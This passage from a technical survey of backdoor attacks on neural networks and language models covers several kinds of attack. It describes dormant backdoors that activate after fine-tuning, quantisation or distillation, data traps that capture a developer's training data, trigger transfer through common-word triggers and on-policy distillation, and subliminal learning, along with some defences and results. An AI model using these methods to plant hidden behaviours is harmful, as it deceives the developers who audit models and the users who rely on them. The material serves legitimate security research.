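The developer then fine-tuned a vision transformer with LoRA on one of five other datasets of everyday objects, flowers, food, pets or scenes. Across the five datasets, the ASR was at most 0.61% before fine-tuning and at least 99.16% afterwards. Accuracy on ordinary images was within two percentage points of a clean model's.

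These are the strongest results for any training-activated backdoor. The same training cut the ASR of a BadNets backdoor, which was active from the start, from over 90% to between 4% and 64%. BadCLIP, an attack designed for models that handle both images and text, kept an ASR of between 74% and 98%. However, all these runs used LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen, and ImageNet is so broad that none of the five datasets is very far from it.

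As in the TransTroj experiments, no ASR is reported for a clean model fine-tuned on the same data, so it is unclear how often the optimised trigger works without the backdoor. Li, Wang and colleagues say the attack needs no knowledge of the developer's task, but the attacker chooses a target class and relies on concepts such as "dog" having similar representations in different datasets. The downstream task presumably still has to include that class.

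### Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues separate the steps that the two-level objective combines. The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of a clean image encoder and searches for a trigger that makes the fine-tuned copies, but not the original, misclassify images. The attacker then poisons the encoder in the ordinary way, training it on the expected downstream task and the backdoor together. Finally, the attacker trains the encoder to stop giving the target label to triggered images, then releases it.

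This last step hides the backdoor without fully removing it. It only has to make some other class score higher than the target class, and the developer's fine-tuning can undo this change while leaving the rest of the backdoor in place.

In one experiment, the developer fine-tuned all the weights of a ResNet-50 to sort satellite images into 45 classes, with "parking lot" as the target class. The ASR was 99.5% after poisoning, 0.01% after hiding and 87.1% after the developer's training. The hidden encoder classified only about 2% of ordinary satellite images correctly, which is no better than guessing. Its low ASR on these images is therefore weak evidence of how it would look in a working satellite classifier, but an auditor would have had no reason to test the encoder on satellite images.

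Jin and colleagues adapted FAB to the same encoder for comparison. The adapted version failed both to stay dormant at release, when its ASR was 97.3%, and to work reliably after fine-tuning, when its ASR was 22.4%. FAB was designed for language models, so a different adaptation might do better. Jin and colleagues did not test Dormant Backdoor, so its near-perfect results still lack an independent check under full fine-tuning.

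#### How far the downstream task can differ

In these experiments, the attacker has a small dataset for the same kind of task as the developer's, but the two datasets share no images. Jin and colleagues tested how much the datasets could differ, using a stricter measure than the ASR. Their flip rate counts only images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is present but not when it is absent.

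The difference between ASR and flip rate is large when there are few classes. A test on tissue samples had only two, "tumour" and "no tumour", and the target was "no tumour". The latent-backdoor attack had an ASR of 57.0% but a flip rate of 1.9%, so nearly all of its apparent success came from images that the model would have labelled "no tumour" anyway. Poison-then-Hide had an ASR of 91.9% and a flip rate of 71.8%.

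The attack also transferred between two satellite datasets that look quite different but both contain parking lots. The flip rate was 87.5% for the ResNet-50, 48.9% for a CLIP encoder and 39.7% for a DINOv2 encoder. The attack did not transfer from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits, evidently because the images differ too much, even though the ten classes are the same. The flip rate was 45.2% when the developer used house numbers and 0.04% with handwritten digits.

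Jin and colleagues therefore claim no transfer to unrelated tasks. They also found that downstream training can erase the backdoor if the developer's data includes most of the images the attacker poisoned, with correct labels. In a single run with LoRA, using a smaller network and images of house numbers, the ASR after training was 55.0%. That is higher than FAB's ASR with LoRA, but one run is not enough to tell how reliable the result is.

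### Distillation as the switch

In distillation, the student may share no weights with its teacher, so an attacker cannot rely on the developer to train weights that already contain a dormant backdoor. De Muri and colleagues found that ordinary backdoors in language models do not reliably pass from teacher to student. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SCAR, an attack designed for distillation. The teacher does not react to the trigger, but a student distilled from it on clean data does.

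SCAR changes the inner level of the objective. The attacker trains a surrogate student to imitate the teacher, and then adjusts the teacher so that the surrogate has the backdoor. Let θ be the teacher's weights and ω*(θ) the weights of a student fully trained on that teacher's outputs. In the notation used above, the attacker minimises

L_rel(θ) + λ L_bd( ω*(θ) )

The difficulty is to find out how the finished student would change if the teacher changed slightly. Chen, Li and colleagues use implicit differentiation, which avoids retracing every training step. At the end of training, the gradient H of the student's loss is approximately zero. If the teacher changes a little, the student's weights must change by just enough to keep H at zero, which gives

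dω*/dθ = −(∂H/∂ω)⁻¹ (∂H/∂θ)

This equation holds only if the student has almost finished learning, so a developer who stops distillation early departs from the attacker's assumptions.

A teacher that does not react to a trigger can still train a student that does. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities on clean inputs, and these influence which features it uses. A plausible explanation of the method is that the attacker prepares the trigger in advance, then adjusts the teacher's probabilities so that the student comes to depend on features that the trigger exploits. If so, the attack should depend on how closely the real student resembles the surrogate. *Taught Well Learned Ill* reports success with several datasets, architectures and distillation methods.

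Distillation can also activate a dormant behaviour in the student's starting weights. Gloaguen and colleagues used their attacked 1B model as the student and a clean model as the teacher. After distillation on medical questions, 8.9% of the student's answers contained advertising, compared with 6.7% after programming and 17.0% after mathematics. The mathematics figure varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.7 percentage points.

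### Quantisation as the switch

Developers often quantise a model before using it, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. The rounding changes the weights slightly and can activate a dormant behaviour, much as training does. Gloaguen and colleagues' 1B model advertised in 0.4% of its answers with 8-bit weights but in 91.8% with 4-bit weights, although they had not designed it for quantisation.

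In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put the dormant behaviour in a LoRA adapter and left the base model untouched. Their content-moderation adapter, for example, is meant to classify requests correctly with the original base model but to label a chosen kind of unsafe request as safe once the developer quantises the base. Quantisation is easier to anticipate than fine-tuning because the base model is public, so the attacker can apply the common quantisation methods to it and calculate the resulting changes.

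### Models that capture their training data

In the attacks above, the developer's training completes a harmful behaviour. An attacker can also tamper with a model so that training stores the developer's data in the weights. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) calls the structures that store the data "data traps".

The simplest trap is one artificial neuron with weights w and bias b. For an input x, it outputs

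h = max( 0, w · x + b )

The attacker sets b so that only a few inputs activate the neuron. Suppose the training example x̂ activates it, and let g be the slope of the training loss with respect to h. One step of SGD with learning rate η then changes the weights by −ηg x̂ and the bias by −ηg. Dividing the first change by the second gives x̂ exactly. If x̂ = (0.2, 0.8) and ηg = 5, the weights change by (−1, −4) and the bias by −5, and the ratio is (0.2, 0.8).

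The attacker sees only the finished model, so later examples must not overwrite the captured one. For any later input x, the value w · x + b is lower than before by

ηg ( x̂ · x + 1 )

If the inputs contain no negative numbers and g is large and positive, this reduction switches the neuron off for the rest of training. To make g large, the attacker connects the neuron to the output through a very large weight. When the neuron becomes active, its effect on the output outweighs that of the rest of the network, and the classifier gives an essentially random answer. With C classes, the answer is wrong with probability 1 − 1/C. When the answer is wrong, training sharply reduces the neuron's output. When it happens to be correct, training increases the neuron's output instead, so the neuron does not switch off and usually captures nothing usable.

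Feng and Tramèr first built 64 such traps into a small network that sorted images into ten classes. Perfectly adjusted traps would capture about 58 examples. They then extended the design to BERT and a vision transformer and recovered dozens of the developer's training examples.

The traps take up capacity that the model would otherwise use for its normal work. In the transformers, Feng and Tramèr removed some features and layers to make room. Traps that fail to close can also disturb the rest of the model during training. Feng and Tramèr describe the loss of usefulness as minimal, but because the design removes working parts of the model, the attacker has to trade accuracy for more traps.

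The design assumes that the developer adds a new output layer and trains the whole model with SGD. An optimiser such as AdamW rescales the change to each weight, which would distort the ratio the attacker uses to recover the example. Feng and Tramèr left LoRA for later work. The most powerful version of the attack also requires access to the fine-tuned weights. With access only to the model's answers, the attacker can still test whether a particular example was in the training data and can recover whole examples from simple models.

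Later work extends the threat to generative language models. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), cited in *Watch Your Steps*, describes an attack in which the maker of a base model later recovers a developer's training data from the fine-tuned version. The recovered text matched the developer's data more closely as training increased from one pass through the data to ten. Longer training on clean data thus made this backdoor more effective, although it weakened many of the backdoors described earlier.

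## How a student model learns its teacher's backdoor

A distilled student normally starts from clean weights, unlike a fine-tuned model. Whether it learns its teacher's backdoor depends mainly on what it copies from the teacher and on trigger exposure, the share of distillation prompts that contain the trigger.

### Three distillation losses

An answer to a prompt is a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. At each position k, the teacher gives every token v in the vocabulary a probability T(v), based on the prompt and the tokens so far. The student's probability for the same token is S(v).

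The simplest form of distillation is to collect the teacher's written answers and fine-tune the student on them. The loss is

L_text = −Σ_k log S(y_k)

This needs nothing from the teacher except text. The student sees which token the teacher wrote, but not how likely the alternatives were.

A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match them along a fixed text:

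L_match = Σ_k Σ_v T(v) log( T(v) / S(v) )

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, introduced earlier as a measure of backdoor side effects. If the teacher assigns a 90% probability to refusing and 10% to complying, its written answer will probably be a refusal, but the student still learns the 10% probability of complying.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. The usual loss is

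L_on = Σ_k Σ_v S(v) log( S(v) / T(v) )

Researchers call this the reverse KL divergence, and the previous one the forward KL divergence, because S and T have changed places. The forward version mainly penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while the reverse version mainly penalises it for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Developers use on-policy distillation because it corrects the student on the kind of text it generates.

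### Students that never meet the trigger

In principle, backdoors should not survive distillation. An attacker usually picks a rare trigger so that nobody sets it off by accident, which means a developer's clean prompts will hardly ever contain it. The teacher will then answer those prompts as a clean model would, and the student will have nothing harmful to imitate.

De Muri and colleagues tested this on six existing backdoors designed to make 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models comply with harmful requests. They distilled each teacher into a clean Llama 2 student by matching probabilities on Alpaca, a popular public set of instructions, and tested the models on 300 harmful requests.

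| Trigger | Teacher's ASR | Student's ASR | Student's FTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of several strings | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several strings together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| A phrase giving the year | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| A mention of a certain company | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| A word at the end, planted through human feedback | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

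No student had an attack success rate (ASR) above 6%, and the largest difference between ASR and false trigger rate (FTR) was three percentage points, or about nine answers. Most of the teachers were poor tests of the argument because their backdoors worked less than 40% of the time. The last test is more convincing because its teacher complied with 93.3% of triggered requests and the student learned almost none of this behavior. The trigger words were absent from the Alpaca instructions or appeared in about 1% of them.

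### Triggers made of common words

The argument depends on the trigger being rare. De Muri and colleagues therefore designed T-MTB, a backdoor triggered by a combination of words that are each common in the datasets developers are likely to use for distillation but rarely occur together. In Alpaca, each of the three words in one such trigger appeared in roughly 3,800 to 5,400 instructions, and all three appeared together in only 128.

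The attacker plants the backdoor by training the teacher on harmful answers to instructions that contain all three words. The attacker also filters the clean training data to remove every instruction that contains any of the words. The teacher therefore gets no examples that teach it to ignore a single word, and each word alone makes the target behaviour slightly more likely. This increase is too small to affect most written answers, but a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities can learn it.

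Small effects from separate words could combine into a working backdoor. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer are −4 when none of a trigger's three words is present, a probability of 1.8%. If each word adds 1.5, one word raises the probability to only 7.6%, so the model still usually answers normally. If the effects add up, all three words together raise it to 62%. A student could then react to the full trigger after learning only the effects of the separate words.

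The main experiments distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 teacher into a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 student. The table shows the student's ASR, with the FTR in brackets, for attackers who chose their trigger words from one or more datasets. The first row shows how often students of a clean teacher comply with harmful requests.

| Attacker planned for | Student trained on Alpaca | On real conversations | On programming | On mathematics |
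|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (clean teacher) | 10% | 9% | 9% | 20% |
| Alpaca | 23.9% (1.9%) | 7.8% (2.2%) | 8.9% (2.3%) | 24.0% (15.8%) |
| Alpaca and conversations | 13.8% (2.2%) | 37.7% (4.2%) | 11.8% (3.2%) | 22.1% (13.4%) |
| The above and programming | 16.9% (2.6%) | 59.9% (6.4%) | 36.9% (9.0%) | 31.3% (19.2%) |
| All four | 14.4% (1.7%) | 47.2% (2.7%) | 20.2% (3.1%) | 35.7% (22.0%) |

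The often-quoted figure of about 60% comes from the best case, in which the attacker planned for three datasets and the developer used the conversations. In the setting most comparable to the tests of the six older backdoors, with Llama 2 as both teacher and student and Alpaca as the dataset, T-MTB reached only 25.3%.

Some of the lower figures are hard to interpret because students of a clean teacher also comply with some harmful requests. An ASR of 7.8%, for example, is below the 9% compliance rate of a clean teacher's student. The trigger still had some effect, because the backdoored teacher's student complied with only 2.2% of harmful requests without it. The attacker had trained the teacher to refuse harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and the student evidently became stricter too. On mathematics data, most of the compliance comes from weakened refusals and has little to do with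 the trigger.

The French-speaking backdoor does not have this problem. Trigger words chosen from Alpaca produced an attack success rate of 62.8% when the developer also used Alpaca, 50.2% with programming data, 13.4% with conversations and 10.6% with mathematics. The rate on mathematics fell to between 0% and 2.5% when the attacker planned for more datasets. The attacker therefore often needs to know only roughly what kind of prompts the developer will use, but very specialised data can block the transfer.

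#### Does the full trigger need to appear?

The student may have learned the backdoor from the 128 Alpaca instructions that contained all three trigger words. To test this, De Muri and colleagues removed every instruction with any trigger word, then put them back in stages, starting with those that contained all three. Most of the rise in ASR came when they restored the instructions with exactly one trigger word, which were by far the most numerous. The student's training data also grew at each stage, so the result may exaggerate the effect of single words. But a one-word trigger transferred poorly, which also supports the idea that several weak signals combine.

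The developer's training settings strongly affect how well the backdoor transfers. With full fine-tuning of the student on Alpaca, multiplying the learning rate by 2.5 raised the ASR from 23.9% to 59.6% but cut the student's score on a general knowledge test from 60% to 51%. With LoRA, one setting reached an ASR of 48.2% with a score of 58%, so a developer would have had little reason to reject the model. Higher learning rates can strengthen a backdoor during distillation because the training signal itself contains it, whereas they tend to erase a backdoor when the developer trains on clean answers.

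#### Earlier attacks on classifiers

Attacks from 2021 to 2024, now mainly of historical interest, had already passed backdoors to students in simpler models. According to De Muri and colleagues, Ge and colleagues optimised an image trigger in 2021 by distilling "shadow" students, and Cheng and colleagues used a similar method for text classification in 2024. Both assumed that the attacker knew the student's training data. Another 2024 attack used features that occur naturally in images as the trigger, for much the same reason that T-MTB uses common words. SCAR, the 2025 attack in which students acquire a backdoor hidden in the teacher, also targets image classifiers.

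Experiments since 2025 show that a complete behaviour can pass between language models. The earlier results on classifiers did not show this, because a classifier only chooses from a short list of labels.

### Text and probabilities compared

T-MTB relies on small differences in probability, so it should fail if the student sees only text. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained some students on the text of the teacher's answers alone, and others to match the teacher's probabilities at each word of the same answers. The 3,000 prompts were general questions from a public dataset, with no triggers added.

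The target behaviour was refusing a harmless request. The teachers, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and Gemma 4 E4B, both refused at least 98% of triggered requests. The table gives the share of triggered requests that the students refused.

| Student | Before distillation, common words | Text, common words | Probabilities, common words | Text, rare word | Probabilities, rare word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
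| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% | 1.5% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% | 2.5% | 41.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 1.0% | 17.0% |

Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities picked up much of the backdoor, while students trained on text picked up essentially none. Without the trigger, the students that matched probabilities refused only 3% to 6% of requests. In both model families, transfer was weaker to the smaller student. Mansurov and colleagues also tried two five-digit numbers as triggers and got results similar to those for the rare word. They repeated the comparison on lists of numbers written by the teacher, to test transfer through unrelated training data.

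Text written by a teacher can pass on other properties of the teacher. In a separate experiment, the same researchers fine-tuned a teacher on science exam questions and had it answer general questions. After training on those answers, the Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters improved from 50.0% to 57.3% on the science exam. When trained on a clean teacher's answers, it scored 49.2%. Knowledge of the exam apparently affects many ordinary answers, whereas a good backdoor leaves them almost unchanged.

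The results for the rare word are surprising, because De Muri and colleagues found an ASR of 0.7% with the same word. Mansurov and colleagues say the earlier students were trained on text, but those students were trained to match probabilities too. A more likely reason for the difference is that the earlier teacher's backdoor worked only 23.3% of the time. The target behaviour also differed. Safety training already teaches a model to refuse, so it may take less further training to make the model refuse than to make it help with a harmful request.

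The students may also have learned something broader than the backdoor. None of them reproduced the teacher's fixed refusal sentence. Many responded that they did not understand the question, which is somewhat reasonable because common words inserted at random make a sentence ungrammatical. Five of one student's 16 refusals of requests containing the rare word cited the word as the problem, for example by claiming that a database query could not contain it. Without control strings, it is impossible to tell whether these students refused only requests with the triggers or would refuse any odd-looking request. Most results also come from a single training run, and the backdoor experiments had no clean teacher for comparison. The undistilled models did answer the same requests, so distillation clearly changed the models' behavior.

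### A few triggered prompts

An attacker can pass on the backdoor more easily if they can put the trigger into some of the distillation prompts, for instance by publishing a set of prompts alongside the teacher. The prompts need no answers, so a developer who inspects them will find no examples of the target behaviour.

Fu and colleagues studied this case with on-policy distillation. Each trigger was an uncommon but ordinary word in a sentence unrelated to the request, such as a remark about an object on a table. The matching clean prompt had a more common word in its place. The researchers distilled four pairs of Llama and Qwen models, using about 10,000 prompts for each pair. Every teacher had an ASR of at least 85% and an FTR of at most 10%.

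When the trigger appeared in 0.5% of the prompts, or about 50 of them, the students complied with between 31.7% and 71.7% of triggered harmful requests. This attack success rate (ASR) rose quickly as more prompts contained the trigger, and at 2% it was above 60% for several of the teacher-student pairs. Other behaviours also transferred at 2%. The ASR was over 90% in every pair for calling a positive film review negative, and between 69% and 77% for writing like a pirate.

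Fu and colleagues compared four distillation methods at 2% exposure, with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters as both teacher and student. All four used the same number of prompts and training steps.

| Method | Text written by | ASR | FTR | Conditional Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, reverse KL | Student | 89.2% | 15.8% | 73.3 points |
| Training on text | Teacher | 56.7% | 6.7% | 50.0 points |
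| Forward KL on fixed text | Teacher | 61.7% | 8.3% | 53.3 points |
| Reverse KL on fixed text | Teacher | 53.3% | 16.7% | 36.7 points |

On-policy distillation transferred the backdoor best. It led the next method by 20 points in the Conditional Gap, though its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. Its lead in attack success rate (ASR) was larger. Reverse KL on the teacher's text did worst, so the choice of divergence alone cannot explain the on-policy result.

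Training on text gave an ASR of 56.7% here, but transferred almost none of the backdoor in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment. Unlike in that experiment, the teacher here answered about 200 triggered prompts, and its harmful answers went straight into the student's training data. Sumit and colleagues' students likewise learned a refusal from 150 triggered examples, in some cases without any teacher. Text therefore seems able to transfer a backdoor when it includes the target behaviour.

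### How a student learns to comply by refusing

In on-policy distillation, the student can learn to answer harmful requests without ever seeing the teacher's harmful answers. This can happen even though the student refuses most of these requests at first, so the teacher mostly scores refusals. The reverse KL divergence of a single token shows how.

Suppose the next token can only begin a refusal or begin a harmful answer. The student gives these a probability of 0.95 and 0.05. Because the trigger is present, the teacher gives them 0.10 and 0.90. The loss at this position is

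0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.90) ≈ 2.14 − 0.14 ≈ 1.99

The loss is in nats because the logarithm is natural. Without the trigger, the loss would be zero if the teacher agreed with the student. The sum includes both terms whichever token the student writes. Training must make compliance more likely to lower the loss, so the student moves towards compliance even when it writes a refusal.

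The size of the push has a simple formula. If the student's probability of complying is p and the teacher's is q, the push on the student's log-odds is

p(1 − p) × [ log-odds(q) − log-odds(p) ]

where the log-odds of p are ln( p / (1 − p) ). For p = 0.05 and q = 0.90, the push is about 0.24. It grows to 0.55 once the student complies half the time, so the change speeds up after it has begun. With a starting probability of 0.001 the push is only 0.009, and with one in a million it is about 0.00002. For the forward KL divergence the push is q − p, or 0.85 in the first case and nearly 0.90 in the others. The reverse version can therefore start very slowly when the target behaviour is improbable.

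#### Two tests of the explanation

If this account is right, the backdoor should transfer even when the student never trains on its own harmful answers. Fu and colleagues removed these answers before calculating the loss. The ASR and Conditional Gap still rose with trigger exposure in all four pairs, much as they had without this filtering. The student evidently learned from the teacher's probabilities at each token of the student's harmless answers. Most of this signal probably comes from the first few tokens, because a backdoored teacher may well continue a refusal once the student has begun one.

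The other test, described earlier, removed the difference between the teacher's probabilities with and without the trigger, and the Conditional Gap fell to almost zero. A derivation by Fu and colleagues explains why this difference matters. Let T_δ(v) be the teacher's probability for token v with the trigger and T_c(v) its probability without it. For the same student and the same preceding text, the trigger changes the loss by

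−Σ_v S(v) log( T_δ(v) / T_c(v) )

The student's log-probabilities cancel, leaving only the trigger's effect on the teacher. In the one-token example, if the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 on the clean input, the result is again 1.99.

In a defence based on the same idea, the developer replaces uncommon words in each prompt with synonyms and has the teacher score the student's answer under both versions. Where the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the student learns from the reworded version. This cut the student's ASR from 89.2% to 15.0% and its Conditional Gap from 73.3 to 10.0 points. A stricter threshold reduced the gap to 2.5 points, but the student then scored 55.7% on following instructions, compared with 71.3% at the recommended threshold. The defence relies on the trigger being an uncommon word, so it would probably miss the everyday words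 that T-MTB uses as triggers.

### Image models and the exposure threshold

Much of the same team also studied models that take both images and text. In *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the trigger was a faint texture in one corner of a picture, and the target behaviour was refusing to describe the picture. Low exposure usually had no effect, but slightly higher exposure had an almost complete effect.

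| Teacher and student | ASR is 0% up to an exposure of | ASR at the next exposure | ASR at the one after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B to 7B | 5% | 3.9% at 7.5% | 99.1% at 10% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B to 7B | 10% | 99.4% at 12.5% | 99.8% at 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 7B | 5% | 66.5% at 7.5% | 99.7% at 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 3B | 7.5% | 72.8% at 10% | 98.6% at 12.5% |
| InternVL2.5, 8B to 8B | 0% | 34.7% at 2.5% | 97.5% at 5% |
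| InternVL2.5, 8B to 2B | 2.5% | 72.0% at 5% | 85.0% at 7.5% |

These are averages of three runs, measured after 400 training steps, or 100 for InternVL. The average FTR never exceeded 2%. Near the threshold, individual runs can differ widely from the average. Qwen's 66.5% average has a standard deviation of 57.6 points, which fits two runs close to 100% and one close to zero.

The text experiments found no such threshold, even though their exposure was much lower. About 50 triggered prompts were enough for an ASR of at least 31.7%, whereas the first LLaVA student met about 320 triggered images at 5% exposure and never refused. The formula for the push suggests a reason. A language model has some chance of complying with a harmful request from the start, but a model that describes pictures almost never begins with an apology. By Fu and colleagues' approximation, the amount of supervision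 needed to start the change is proportional to

1 / [ p₀ (h − z₀) ]

where p₀ is the student's initial probability of refusing, z₀ its log-odds, and h the level towards which the teacher pulls them. A target behaviour that is a thousand times less probable at the start therefore needs several hundred times as much supervision. The two sets of experiments differ in too many other ways to show that this is the whole explanation.

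The threshold also depends on how long the developer trains. One LLaVA student had an ASR of zero after 150 steps, about 90% after 200 and nearly 100% after 300. A developer who tested it at step 150 would not have detected the backdoor, even with the correct trigger. In both image models for which the researchers tracked probabilities, the probability that a response would begin with a refusal rose before refusals became common.

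#### Whether the student has to keep writing

Once a student starts refusing, it writes more refusals, which the teacher then reinforces token by token. Fu and colleagues expected the student to learn the backdoor through this feedback. They repeated the test with a Qwen student at 10% exposure, comparing answers the student rewrote throughout training with answers it wrote once at the start.

After 400 steps, the attack success rate was 74.0% with fresh answers and 0.4% with the original ones. After 800 steps, it was 98.1% with fresh answers and 98.9% with the original ones. Fresh answers made the backdoor appear earlier, but the teacher's probabilities were enough to install the backdoor without fresh answers.

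Removing refusals from the student's answers also made little difference. The ASR of the six students stayed between 78% and almost 100%. The same filter substantially reduced the ASR in offline distillation for the two pairs on which the researchers tested it. Filtering out bad answers is thus a reasonable precaution for a developer who trains on a teacher's text, but it gives little protection in on-policy distillation.

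To save memory, developers often compare the two models on only the K most likely tokens instead of the whole vocabulary, which can make the problem worse. When the researchers used the teacher's ten most likely tokens, an exposure of 2.5% produced an ASR of 100%, but the FTR was also 100% because the student had learned to refuse every picture. With the student's ten most likely tokens, the ASR passed 90% only at an exposure of 12.5%, and the FTR was 0.9%.

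#### No added triggers

The last experiment in the image study again assumes that the attacker cannot alter the developer's data. As the table shows, an ordinary visual backdoor did not transfer at zero exposure, so Fu and colleagues trained a different kind of teacher. Its trigger was a faint random texture across the whole picture, and its training examples paired this texture with normal descriptions. An extra penalty trained the teacher to give tokens that begin a refusal a combined probability of up to 20%, depending on the strength of the texture. This was meant to make refusal slightly more probable while the teacher kept describing pictures normally.

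After on-policy distillation on clean photographs, the Qwen student with 3 billion parameters refused 73.0% of pictures with the texture and 5.0% of those without it. With a stronger penalty, it refused 85.4% and 12.9% respectively, and its descriptions became slightly worse. As with T-MTB, the attacker seems to benefit from a trigger whose parts occur naturally. Many photographs contain fine, irregular textures, and these may activate the teacher's slight tendency to refuse.

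This would explain how some of the signal reaches the student, but not why the student refuses so often. The penalty stops once the teacher's probability of beginning a refusal reaches 20%, and a student that copied the teacher perfectly should not begin a refusal much more often than that. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is unclear. They tested only students from the same model family as their teachers, so the result may depend on similarities that a student from another family would lack.

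## Backdoor transfer through unrelated training data

A student model can acquire a trait from its teacher by training on data that has no visible relation to the trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning. When the trait is a backdoor, neither the trigger nor the target behaviour appears in the data, so a developer could read every example without finding anything wrong.

In the distillation experiments described so far, the data usually contained the trigger, some of its words, or at least a chance for the teacher to show the target behaviour. Mansurov and colleagues' student models learned to refuse from prompts without the trigger, but a teacher answering ordinary questions always gives some small probability to a refusal, whereas a list of numbers gives it no chance to show the target behaviour.

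### Owls and number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 in *Subliminal Learning*, which *Nature* published the following year. They gave a language model a system prompt saying it loved owls, asked it to continue sequences of random numbers, and discarded every answer that was not purely numbers in the right format. This removed 23% to 38% of the answers, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Cloud and colleagues then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the system prompt. This student model named owls as its favourite animal more often than it had before fine-tuning.

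The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning, and when its preference comes from fine-tuning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a teacher with a preference for wolves and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

### Why unrelated outputs can carry a trait

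Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, cannot move the student away from what the teacher was trained to do. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of this theorem for small classifiers.

Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, L_T the teacher's training loss and g the gradient of that loss at θ₀. The teacher takes one small step of size ε, which changes its weights by

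Δ_T = −εg

The student then imitates the teacher on some input x. Let J be the table of numbers that gives how much each output on x changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student minimises half the squared difference, one step with learning rate α changes its weights by

Δ_S = α JᵀJ Δ_T

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The effect on the teacher's loss, measured on the student, is approximately

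g · Δ_S = −(α/ε) ‖JΔ_T‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the student's step either lowers the teacher's loss or leaves it unchanged. The input x affects only J, so x can be a photograph, a number sequence or noise.

Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0, and the teacher's training moves them to 0.1 and 0.2. On an unrelated input, the output is three times the first weight minus the second, so the teacher outputs 0.1 and the student, which still has the starting weights, outputs 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step toward the teacher's output moves the student's weights by 0.03 and −0.01. The second weight moves the wrong way, but the inner product with the teacher's change is 0.003 − 0.002 = 0.001, so the student still moves slightly in the teacher's direction. If the output were twice the first weight minus the second, teacher and student would both output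 0, and the student's weights would not change.

#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem allows for cases with no transfer at all, as in the last example, and Zhang and Chen (2026) show how this can happen in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. They trained small networks to classify both handwritten digits and clothing, then taught a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the clean network and matched only the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. With a very narrow network, the student confused trousers with sandals about 41% as often as its teacher. The rate was about 95% for quantum networks, the paper's main subject, and close to zero for convolutional networks, the usual type for images. The confusion had no trigger, but the near-zero rate suggests that a network can keep two tasks separate enough that its outputs on one reveal little about the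 other.

The theorem also concerns the teacher's whole training loss, which for a teacher with a backdoor covers both the target behaviour on triggered inputs and normal answers on everything else. This total can fall while the part for triggered inputs stays the same or rises. The theorem does not strictly apply when the trait comes from a system prompt, as in the original owl experiment, because the teacher's weights have not changed.

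Finally, the guarantee covers one training step from the shared starting point, whereas real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small digit classifier with three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. The student matched only these outputs, on images of random noise, and still classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

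At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradients of the imitation loss and the digit-classification loss. Their inner product, the same kind of quantity that determines whether benign fine-tuning weakens a backdoor, was positive on 78% of steps. But the gradients were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When they removed the small shared component from each step, digit-classification accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student imitated the extra outputs as well as before. The student therefore learned the task through the accumulation of this small component over many steps.

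### A backdoor passed on through numbers

Most studies of subliminal learning use simple preferences, which a model shows on any relevant question. A backdoor is harder to pass on because the student must learn both a behaviour and when to show it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters. The trigger was a female name in the prompt, and the target behaviour was answering in French.

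They fine-tuned each of three teachers on 226 prompts with female names and French answers, 226 with male names and English answers, and 2,057 with no names and English answers. On average, the teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with female names from their training, 95.1% of those with new female names, and 0.0% of those with male names or no names.

Each teacher then continued 200,000 number sequences. The researchers dropped any continuation that the original model would also have given. Of the rest, they kept the half most characteristic of the teacher, measured by how much more probable each was under the teacher than under the original model. This left about 90,000 sequences, none of which contained names or French.

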